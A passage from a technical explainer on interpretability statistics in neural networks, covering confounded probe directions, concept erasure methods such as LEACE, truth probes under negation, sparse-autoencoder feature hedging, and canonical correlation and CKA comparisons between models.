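The concept in *SKIN-DEEP* was prominent in the activations, but Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found a concept that variance would not have revealed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn, each with facts about different people, whose names they had replaced with made-up aliases. Then they asked the model about the aliases and tested whether its activations showed when it had learned about each person. A logistic probe distinguished people from the first and last datasets with over 90% accuracy, including for people it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell to 50% when they shuffled the labels or fine-tuned on all six datasets mixed together from the start.

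PCA showed no sign of this in a version of the experiment with two datasets. The first component accounted for less than 7% of the variance and the first ten together for less than 30%. On a plot of the first two components, the early and late groups overlapped completely.

A probe can be accurate even when the leading principal components don't show the signal it uses. For two equally common Gaussian classes, 90% accuracy requires the means to be 2.56 within-class standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. By the p(1 − p) rule, this separation adds 0.25 × 2.56² = 1.64 times the within-class variance in that direction. The model has d = 2,048, so if the within-class variance in that direction equals the average variance per dimension, the difference between the classes accounts for about 0.08% of the total variance. A component with 7% of the total has about 140 times the average,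 so PCA would rank it far ahead of the probe's direction.

PCA did find the order of training when Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied it to the mean activations of the six datasets instead of the individual activations. The first component then accounted for 72% of the variance, because averaging over thousands of people had removed most of the variation within each dataset. The six means lay along a slight curve in the plane of the first two components, but that plane contained only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. Computing the means also required labels for which dataset each person came from, and PCA was meant to find the order without labels.

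## Concepts that vary together: confounded directions

A difference of means also picks up whatever tends to vary with the concept. If the polite messages in a dataset are also longer than the rude ones, the difference between their mean activations reflects length as well as politeness. Statisticians call length a confounder here.

### A model with one confounder

Suppose that an activation is

h = cv + zu + noise,

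where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and z does the same for the confounder. The directions v and u are perpendicular unit vectors, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. The confounder is present in 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones. The mean activations are then v + 0.9u and 0.1u, so the difference of means is

δ = v + 0.8u.

This is 39 degrees away from v, and more data of the same kind won't bring it closer.

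Fisher's direction also depends on the within-class covariance W. Within each class, z has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so W = σ²I + 0.09uuᵀ and

W⁻¹δ ∝ v + [0.8σ² / (σ² + 0.09)] u.

The weight on u is 0.73 when the noise variance is 1, but only 0.08 when it is 0.01. The improvement comes from the counterexamples, the 10% of each class in which the concept and the confounder disagree. With little noise, these examples stand out as variation along u within a class, and Fisher's formula gives less weight to directions that vary within classes. With a lot of noise, they are hard to distinguish from the noise, and the confounder remains useful evidence about the concept.

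We can test both directions on new data with the association reversed, so that the confounder is present in 10% of the positive examples and 90% of the negative ones.

| Noise variance | Direction | Weight on u | AUROC, same association | AUROC, reversed association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 1 | Fisher | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | Difference of means | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
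| 0.01 | Fisher | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A stronger confounder widens the gap between the two methods. If the confounder moves activations five times as far as the concept does and the noise variance is 1, the difference of means is v + 4u, which has a cosine of 0.24 with v. Fisher's direction is v + 1.23u, which has a cosine of 0.63 with v.

So confounding can affect the difference of means more than the other direction. This is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's argument for mass-mean probing, because the unrelated feature in their argument varies independently of truth, and in that case the difference of means is right. But the means and covariances can be the same whether the other feature varies with the label or independently of it. If the concept itself moved activations by v + 0.8u, and an independent feature with variance 0.09 lay along u, then δ and W would be the same as in the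 confounded model. Researchers therefore can't tell which direction to trust by computing both, and have to know what else varies with the label.

If the confounder is present in every positive example and no negative one, no method can separate it from the concept, because the data are the same as if a single concept lay along v + u. Near-perfect confounding can have the same effect in a small sample. With 50 examples per class and the confounder present in 99% of positives and 1% of negatives, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no counterexample.

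### Classical remedies

The most reliable remedy is to choose examples that balance the confounder. In a factorial design, which Fisher promoted for agricultural experiments in the 1920s, the researcher collects equal numbers of all four combinations of concept and confounder. Half of each class then has the confounder, so u cancels and the difference of means is v. The researcher must know the confounder in advance and be able to find or write examples of every combination. If the concept has a different effect when the confounder is present, which statisticians call an interaction, the difference of means is an average of two directions and may not match either one.

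When the data already exist, analysis of covariance can adjust for an imbalance. The researcher fits

h = a + bc + gz

by least squares, where a, b and g are vectors. The estimate of g comes from comparing examples with and without the confounder inside the same class, and b equals the difference of means minus 0.8g, which is v. The adjustment makes the estimate noisier. If r is the correlation between c and z, the sampling variance of b is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be in a balanced design of the same size. Here r = 0.8, so the factor is 2.8.

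This method assumes that the confounder has the same effect in both classes and that its labels are correct. If a random 10% of the confounder labels are wrong, b is v + 0.49u, so the adjustment removes less than half of the contamination.

Partial correlation, which George Udny Yule developed in the 1890s, applies the same idea to a single score. For a score s, the correlation with c when z is held constant is

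(r_sc − r_sz r_cz) / √[(1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_cz²)].

In the model with noise variance 0.01, the projection of h onto u has a correlation of 0.78 with the concept, so it would look like a good detector. But its partial correlation with the concept, controlling for the confounder, is zero. The partial correlation formula assumes linear relationships and cannot correct for a confounder that nobody has labelled.

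### Concept erasure

We can also compute a partial correlation by predicting both variables from z, subtracting the predictions, and correlating what is left. Concept erasure applies the same subtraction to whole activations to remove a concept such as gender. Researchers use it to make classifiers fairer and to test whether a model relies on the concept.

An early method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the component of every activation along the probe's weights, and repeats this until new probes fail. In a test on BERT with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

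*LEACE* (2023) reports that test and gives a method that needs to remove only 17 dimensions. For a yes-or-no concept, it replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − δ [δᵀT⁻¹(h − m)] / (δᵀT⁻¹δ),

where δ is now the difference of means for the concept to be erased, m is the overall mean and T is the total covariance. In the terms of the section on Fisher, it reads the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. This is also the residual from a regression, with one change from classical adjustment. Instead of the concept's true label, which may not be available for new activations, the regression uses the best linear prediction of the label from the activation itself.

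The method rests on the theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, under every convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced with its class mean. If those means are equal, the classifier can't beat a constant. To show that equal means are also necessary, take a logistic probe with zero weights that predicts p, the share of positive examples, for every input. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ, where δ is the positive class mean minus the negative class mean, so unless δ is zero, moving the weights slightly along δ improves the probe.

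Many edits make the class means equal, including projecting out δ. *LEACE* proves that, of these, its edit changes the activations least in mean square. In the two-dimensional example from the section on Fisher, where both coordinates share noise, the mean squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for the projection. The two edits are the same when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves for steering that removes a direction.

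The choice of method can change conclusions about a model. Removing part-of-speech information from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with LEACE raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model does seem to use part-of-speech information, but the older method would have exaggerated how much.

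### Erasing one of two correlated concepts

Erasure relies on estimated directions, so confounding affects it too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied this for INLP in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They proved that a maximum-margin probe can give weight to correlated features even when the concept's own features alone can classify every example correctly. This happens when the correlated features help with the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the margin. Projecting out the probe's weights then damages those features as well.

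They tested this with text classifiers that didn't use the concept, because every training example had the same value of it. Erasing the concept should not have harmed these classifiers. One of them predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP eventually reduced it to random guessing at every correlation between the concept and the task that they tried, except zero. On two sets of tweets, classifier accuracy fell below 60%. A drop in accuracy after erasure therefore doesn't show that a classifier relied on the concept.

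Stopping early can leave the classifier more dependent on the concept than it was at the start. In an artificial dataset where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after seven rounds. By then, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not used the concept.

LEACE removes far fewer dimensions, but correlation still causes problems. Suppose we use it to erase the confounder from the model above, with the two classes equally common. The difference of means for the confounder is u + 0.8v, so erasure also removes part of the concept. In the plane of u and v, it leaves only c − 0.8z plus noise. This quantity has the same average with and without the confounder, as the theorem requires. But positive examples with the confounder now score 0.2 before noise, close to the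 0 of negative examples without it, and these are the two most common kinds. Positive examples without the confounder score 1, so anyone who knows the concept is present can still use the score to tell whether the confounder is present.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a task label and a concept are correlated, no edit can make the concept linearly unreadable both overall and within each task class without also destroying the linear signal for the task.

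He and colleagues' main example is close to the 90/10 model. Among 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of those showing a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. They wanted to hide the tube, which reveals past treatment, from anyone using the activations to diagnose a collapsed lung. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear probe for the diagnosis from 0.91 to 0.73. Most of the loss was in detecting collapsed lungs in patients who also had a tube. The AUROC for distinguishing these patients from those with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, whereas for patients with a collapsed lung but no tube it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.77, down from 0.87.

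The alternative proposed by He and colleagues equalises the means separately within each diagnosis. In the model above, this removes u and keeps v. On the X-rays, it restored the AUROC for the diagnosis to 0.87 and left the attacker's AUROC at 0.77. Its advantage depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them only weakly correlated, the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

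Neither version protects against nonlinear classifiers. On the face photographs, linear probes trained after LEACE detected the erased attribute in new images with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

### True statements with "not" in them

The best-known case of confounding in language models involves probes for truth. In 2023, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements failed on statements containing "not". Based on Marks and Tegmark's data, the probes may have learned how probable a statement is instead of whether it is true. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the log-probability of statements about which country a city is in had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth. For negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most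 likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false.

Suppose truth shifts activations by v, and something like a close association between the city and the country shifts them by u. The difference of means is roughly v + u for affirmative statements and v − u for negated ones. If we project negated statements onto the affirmative direction, the gap between true and false is ‖v‖² − ‖u‖², assuming v and u are perpendicular. A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore still works on negated ones if v is longer than u, drops to chance if they are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if u is longer.

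Training on both kinds of statement cancels u, as in a factorial design, and Marks and Tegmark combined affirmative and negated datasets for this reason. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that both directions matter. In their account, truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction that works for all statements and another that reverses under negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes them as

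t_G ∝ t_A + t_N and t_P ∝ t_A − t_N,

where t_A and t_N are the differences of means for affirmative and negated statements. Analysts of factorial experiments use the same two sums. The general direction t_G is the main effect of truth, and t_P is the interaction between truth and negation.

Later tests show that the relative size of the two depends on the model and the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but the test used only one layer of each model and counted even an AUROC just above 0.5 as success.

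The choice of layer matters a great deal. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, however, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it nearly always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition partway through the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also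 used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the differences it found between models may reflect how far each model was through this transition at the layer probed.

Balancing affirmative and negated statements deals with only one confounder. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those trained without it. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason, since probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Directions also failed to carry over to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational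 formats*, found that truth probes carried over well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer conversations.

### Predicting which instruction a model will follow

Researchers can check for confounding by measuring how well they can predict the label without any activations. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a study of conflicting instructions. A chatbot's developer gives it instructions in a system prompt, and the user may ask for something incompatible, such as plain text when the system prompt requires the data format JSON. Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 such conflicts, each in several styles and with the two instructions in either order, and trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow.

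For Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of cases, the best balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for Fisher's discriminant, where chance is 0.5. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the styles and the order of the instructions reached 0.80, almost the same as the difference of means. Similar scores don't prove that the two used the same information, but a pooled difference of means will include the type of conflict if the model follows the system prompt more often for some types than others.

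Fisher's discriminant beat the baseline by 17 points, but the baseline was a logistic regression that added separate contributions from the type of conflict and the order, so it couldn't represent an interaction between them. For example, if the model tends to write plain text rather than JSON no matter who asks for it, it will follow the system prompt in one order and the user in the other. A fairer baseline would include this interaction, which is like the one between truth and negation.

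The three probes pointed in very different directions. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.02 between the difference of means and Fisher's direction, 0.07 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between Fisher's direction and logistic regression. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. The difference between filters and patterns explains part of this. Sampling noise probably contributes too, since the logistic probe had only 5,000 examples.

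Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried steering the model with four of the conflicts. They counted only coherent responses, because one setting appeared to raise compliance but 98% of its output was repetition. Fisher's direction raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 13% to 16%. The average of four logistic probes, each trained on a single conflict, was the most effective direction and raised the rate to 53%.

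This average resembles a classical adjustment. Within one conflict, the type of conflict can't act as a confounder, and averaging reduces what is specific to each conflict. But that may not be the whole explanation, because a single probe trained on all four conflicts together had a high cosine similarity with the average, yet steered much less well. The average also had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and order. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not report steering with the difference of means.

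### Feature hedging in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can confound concepts even though they are trained without labels. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this by training an SAE with only one feature on artificial activations containing two concepts, along perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂. Ideally the feature would represent only the first concept, which was more common, but it often mixed in some of the second, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging.

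The squared rebuilding error explains why. Suppose the feature is active, with strength 1, exactly when the first concept is present. To minimise the error, the SAE has to output the mean activation with the concept when the feature is active, and the mean activation without it otherwise. The decoder also has a constant term, which takes care of the second mean, so the feature's dictionary entry must be the difference between the two. This is the difference of means again:

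v₁ + [P(second | first) − P(second | no first)] v₂.

The bracketed term is the difference between how often the second concept occurs when the first is present and when it is absent. It was 0.8 in the model at the start of this section. The formula correctly predicts the sign of the mixing in the experiments, apart from the effect of a strong sparsity penalty.

| Second concept | Frequency with the first | Frequency without it | Predicted amount of v₂ | What the SAE learned |
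|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Occurs only with the first | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter as much v₂ as v₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some v₂, but none with a strong sparsity penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of v₂ |

A strong penalty helps in the third case because a feature that includes some of v₂ also becomes active when the second concept occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. It doesn't help in the second case, where the second concept never occurs alone, or in the fourth, where the negative component makes the feature less active. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second feature, it separated the correlated concepts correctly. But if one concept occurs only with the other, a wide enough SAE has a different problem, called absorption. For example, a feature for American cities may not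 respond to New York because New York has its own feature.

Language models probably represent more concepts than any SAE has features, so some hedging seems likely. To measure it, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training, with an unextended copy as a control. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, that part should disappear from the old one. They measured how far the old features' dictionary entries moved within the space spanned by the new entries, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

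In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features trained on Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much greater at 4,096 features and below, and still above zero at the largest size. The comparison with random directions may overstate hedging, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the old entries drift mainly along the high-variance directions during training, they will overlap with the new features more than with random directions even without hedging.

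In an SAE with 8,192 features, a single added feature responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such links but also has other uses.

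## Canonical correlation: comparing layers and models

The methods so far find directions in a single set of activations. Researchers also compare two sets, for example to test whether two separately trained networks have learned the same things. Comparing them one neuron at a time rarely works, because neuron 12 in one network has no particular counterpart in the other. Hotelling's canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem by comparing the best-matching linear combinations of the two sets. However, it finds good matches even between unrelated sets.

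### Whitening both sets

Suppose we run the same n inputs through two layers, which may belong to different networks, and record activations x and y. Let T_x and T_y be their total covariances, and let C be the cross-covariance, whose entry (i, j) is the covariance between coordinate i of x and coordinate j of y. We want weights a and b that make the scores aᵀx and bᵀy correlate as highly as possible. Their correlation is

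aᵀCb / √(aᵀT_x a · bᵀT_y b).

Whitening solves this, as it did for Fisher's criterion. Put u = T_x^(1/2)a and v = T_y^(1/2)b, and the correlation becomes

uᵀKv / (‖u‖‖v‖), where K = T_x^(−1/2) C T_y^(−1/2).

K is the cross-covariance after whitening each set with its own covariance. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch. The largest singular value of K is the highest correlation we can get between a score from one set and a score from the other. The next is the highest we can get from a new pair of scores uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Two layers of width d therefore have d canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1.

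Fisher's discriminant is a special case of canonical correlation. If y is a single 0/1 label, C is p(1 − p)δ, and converting back from the whitened coordinates gives the direction a ∝ T_x⁻¹δ.

Replacing x with Ax, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, because we can compute the same scores from Ax as from x. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) considered this invariance a major advantage. It lets researchers compare layers of different widths and architectures without first matching up their neurons. It also fits how networks use activations, since we can apply A to a layer's activations and the inverse of A to the next layer's weights without changing the output.

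### Correlations between unrelated layers

CCA chooses the weights to maximize the correlations, so chance inflates them. Suppose x and y are independent Gaussian activations of equal width d. Over n inputs, each score is a list of n numbers. After centring, the scores from each layer fill a random d-dimensional subspace of an (n − 1)-dimensional space. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. A random unit vector projected onto a d-dimensional subspace keeps on average d/(n − 1) of its squared length, so the mean squared canonical correlation is d/(n − 1).

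The largest one is much higher. Kenneth Wachter's work on random matrices from around 1980 implies that for large d and n, the largest squared correlation tends to 4a(1 − a), where a = d/n is at most one half. When a is above one half, the two subspaces must share at least one direction, and any shared direction has a correlation of exactly 1. The table shows what to expect from unrelated layers with d = 1,000.

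| Inputs | Mean squared correlation | Largest squared correlation | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With 1,000 inputs or fewer, every canonical correlation is 1. This is Cover's problem again, with a second set of activations in place of the labels. As before, it helps to choose the weights on one set of inputs and compute the correlations on another. The correlations between unrelated layers then average zero.

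### From SVCCA to kernel alignment

According to Raghu and colleagues, nobody had used CCA to compare deep networks before. Their method, singular vector CCA, first runs PCA on each layer and keeps enough components to account for 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to the components kept from two layers and averages the correlations. They dropped the remaining components because they found that low-variance directions were mostly noise. Dropping them also lowers the average correlation expected by chance, which depends on the number of directions kept.

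The experiments mainly used image classifiers. In one layer with 512 neurons, the first 25 directions shared with a second network gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Comparing each layer during training with its final state showed that the early layers settled first.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many canonical directions kept changing long after a network's performance had levelled off, and concluded that these directions were noise. Their projection-weighted CCA changes the average of the correlations to give more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations. With this measure, networks trained on correct labels resembled each other in later layers more than networks trained on random labels did. Wider networks also resembled each other more than narrow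 ones did.

Chance could produce a result like the one on width, but Morcos and colleagues guarded against this by comparing a random 128 filters from each network, whatever its width. If they used all 50,000 training images of their dataset, CIFAR-10, the expected mean squared correlation between unrelated layers would be only about 0.003.

In 1941, Maurice Bartlett published a test for how many canonical correlations are larger than noise would produce. Morcos and colleagues describe it in an appendix but leave it for future work because it requires a lot of computation. It might not have helped with wide layers, since its standard approximation assumes many more examples than variables.

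Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected to invariance under invertible linear maps. They proved that every similarity score with this invariance is useless when layers are at least as wide as the number of inputs. If matrices X and Y hold the activations of two equally wide layers, with one row per input and linearly independent rows, then some invertible matrix A gives XA = Y. A score that ignores A must therefore rate X and Y as equally similar to any third layer.

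Their other objection applies regardless of the number of inputs. A score that is invariant to A doesn't depend on how much the activations vary in each direction, but training does. In linear models, for example, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance. Separately trained networks also tend to have similar leading principal components, and a score that leaves out variance misses this similarity.

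Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖T_x‖ ‖T_y‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It uses the cross-covariance without whitening. Rotating either set or multiplying all of its activations by the same number makes no difference to CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does.

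For example, suppose two layers each have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 9 and 1 like the cigars in the first section, and only one coordinate is the same in both layers. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5 whichever coordinate they share. CKA is 0.99 if they share the high-variance one and 0.01 if they share the other. Because high-variance directions dominate CKA, it is robust to noise in low-variance directions but can also miss important signals there. The signal that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found for when a model had learned about a person accounted for only about 0.08% of the variance, so CKA would barely change if one of two networks lacked it.

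To compare the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding one. They used ten-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and transformers trained to translate English into German. In the transformers, they took activations from four places within each sublayer, and the table gives the range of results across those places.

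| Score | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

Guessing would be right about 11% of the time in the convolutional networks and 8% in the transformers. The convolutional result made CKA the standard choice, but CCA worked well on the transformers and beat linear CKA at three of the four places.

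Differences in width may explain much of this contrast. When two unrelated layers differ in width, their mean squared canonical correlation is the width of the wider one divided by n − 1, where n is the number of images. The first convolutional layer has 16 channels on a 32 × 32 image, or 16,384 values if every position counts separately. With 50,000 images, an unrelated narrower layer would have a mean squared correlation of 0.33 with this layer, but about 0.08 with a later layer of 4,096 values. CCA would therefore tend to match every layer to the wide early layers. The transformers' layers all have the same width, so this bias would not arise there.

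Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which Paul Robert and Yves Escoufier introduced in 1976. They also connect it to CCA through Hrishikesh Vinod's canonical ridge, also from 1976, which adds κI to each covariance before inverting it. With suitable scaling, κ = 0 gives CCA and a very large κ gives CKA. Adding κI to the covariance also connects Fisher's direction with the difference of means.

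CKA is still biased upwards by chance. For two independent round clouds of width d, its expected value is about

d / (n + d),

or 0.2 for d = 1,000 and n = 4,000, and 0.5 for n = 1,000. If a few principal components dominate the variance, as they often do in networks, a smaller effective number of dimensions takes the place of d. Statisticians already knew about the problem. In 2009, Age Smilde and colleagues showed that the RV coefficient is misleadingly high for data with more variables than samples, and proposed a corrected version.

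### Do capable models converge?

The bias began to matter more when researchers compared models of different sizes. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from images and another from text. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between language and vision models rise with the language model's ability, but more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper.

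*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that width and depth both inflate similarity scores. Width matters because the chance level of CKA rises with d/n, the ratio of width to number of inputs, so wider models score higher by chance when the number of inputs is fixed. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With 32 layers in one model and 24 in the other, this is the best of 768 comparisons. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of pure noise, the maximum CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

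Their correction needs no formula for the chance level. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that the activation for one picture is paired with the activation for some other picture's caption, and recompute the score. Many shuffles give the null distribution. If τ is the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to all layers and take the maximum again, so the threshold allows for the search. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores. The procedure for maxima is a classical one, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described in 1993.

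Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The ratio d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, which for round clouds would put the chance level of CKA between 0.16 and 0.89.

They compared CKA with a score based on neighbours. For each input, this score counts how many of the ten most similar other inputs are the same in both models. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours (10/1,023), whatever their width. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability.

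| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in the global scores therefore largely disappears, although 0.45 is still above zero, while the trend in shared neighbours remains. The distances to those neighbours did not match across models, since a version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Comparisons between video and language models gave similar results, though the neighbour scores rose with language ability only for the larger video models.

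Gröger and colleagues propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic version, which implies it. They also note that a lack of evidence for global convergence doesn't prove its absence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes, more sceptically, that agreement about neighbours doesn't justify claims about a single underlying reality.

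### Neighbours, distances and the choice of layer

CKA and shared neighbours differ in two ways. CKA uses all the inputs at once and depends on numerical similarities, whereas the neighbour score is local and depends only on which inputs are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tried to separate these two differences. For a global score that does not compare numerical distances, it used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted how many links were the same in both models.

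After calibration, this score also rose with ability, and all 204 pairs of models scored above chance. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence is not limited to local neighbourhoods.

However, their global score is more local than its name suggests. The minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's links join an input to its nearest neighbour. A high correlation between the two scores is therefore unsurprising, and agreement on the tree is weaker evidence of global convergence than agreement on large distances would be.

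Their results on distances are more convincing. They gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models, and gradually made this penalty stricter. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. A stricter penalty necessarily lowers the scores, but it also flattened the upward trend with ability for both. So models seem to be more alike in which inputs they group together than in how far apart they place them.

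Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that global convergence has not been ruled out, because the way the calibration treats a maximum over layers can make the trend in CKA disappear. They also point out that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from shared neighbours, a much weaker criterion than the full convergence in the hypothesis.

Calibrating a maximum could hide real similarity. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.5 where chance would give 0.1, and another pair scores 0.6 by chance. The maximum is 0.6 both before and after shuffling, so the calibrated score is zero even though the first pair is clearly related. The neighbour score avoids this because its chance level is about 1% for every pair of layers. Researchers could test this explanation by subtracting each pair's chance level before taking the maximum, then using shuffles to correct for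 searching over many pairs.

Another limitation is that shuffling only tests whether two models have anything in common. They can score above chance just because both represent the length of a caption or the general topic of a picture, so statistical significance by itself is weak evidence that they share a model of reality.

### Rotating one model onto another

A similarity score doesn't translate directions in one model into directions in another. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment does this by looking for the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other. With the centred activations of the two models in the rows of X and Y, it minimises

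‖XR − Y‖²

over all matrices R with RᵀR = I. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXR), and only the last term depends on R. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ. Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966.

CCA also uses a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance, but whitens both sets first. Procrustes alignment preserves lengths and angles. Samuel Smith and colleagues found in 2017 that it matched word vectors from different languages better than CCA did. The trend in Procrustes distance disappeared after calibration, which suggests that Procrustes alignment can fit noise too. When there are far fewer inputs than dimensions, some rotation will map almost any round cloud of points onto any other, so researchers should test the fit on new inputs.

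In May 2026, the independent researcher Jordan McCann applied the method to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Several papers had reported that SAEs trained on different models learn similar features. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024) found high correlations between individual features from different language models. In a LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal - but only up to an unknown random rotation*, McCann argues that the features are the same but that their coordinates are rotated differently in each model. The accompanying paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), gives the details.

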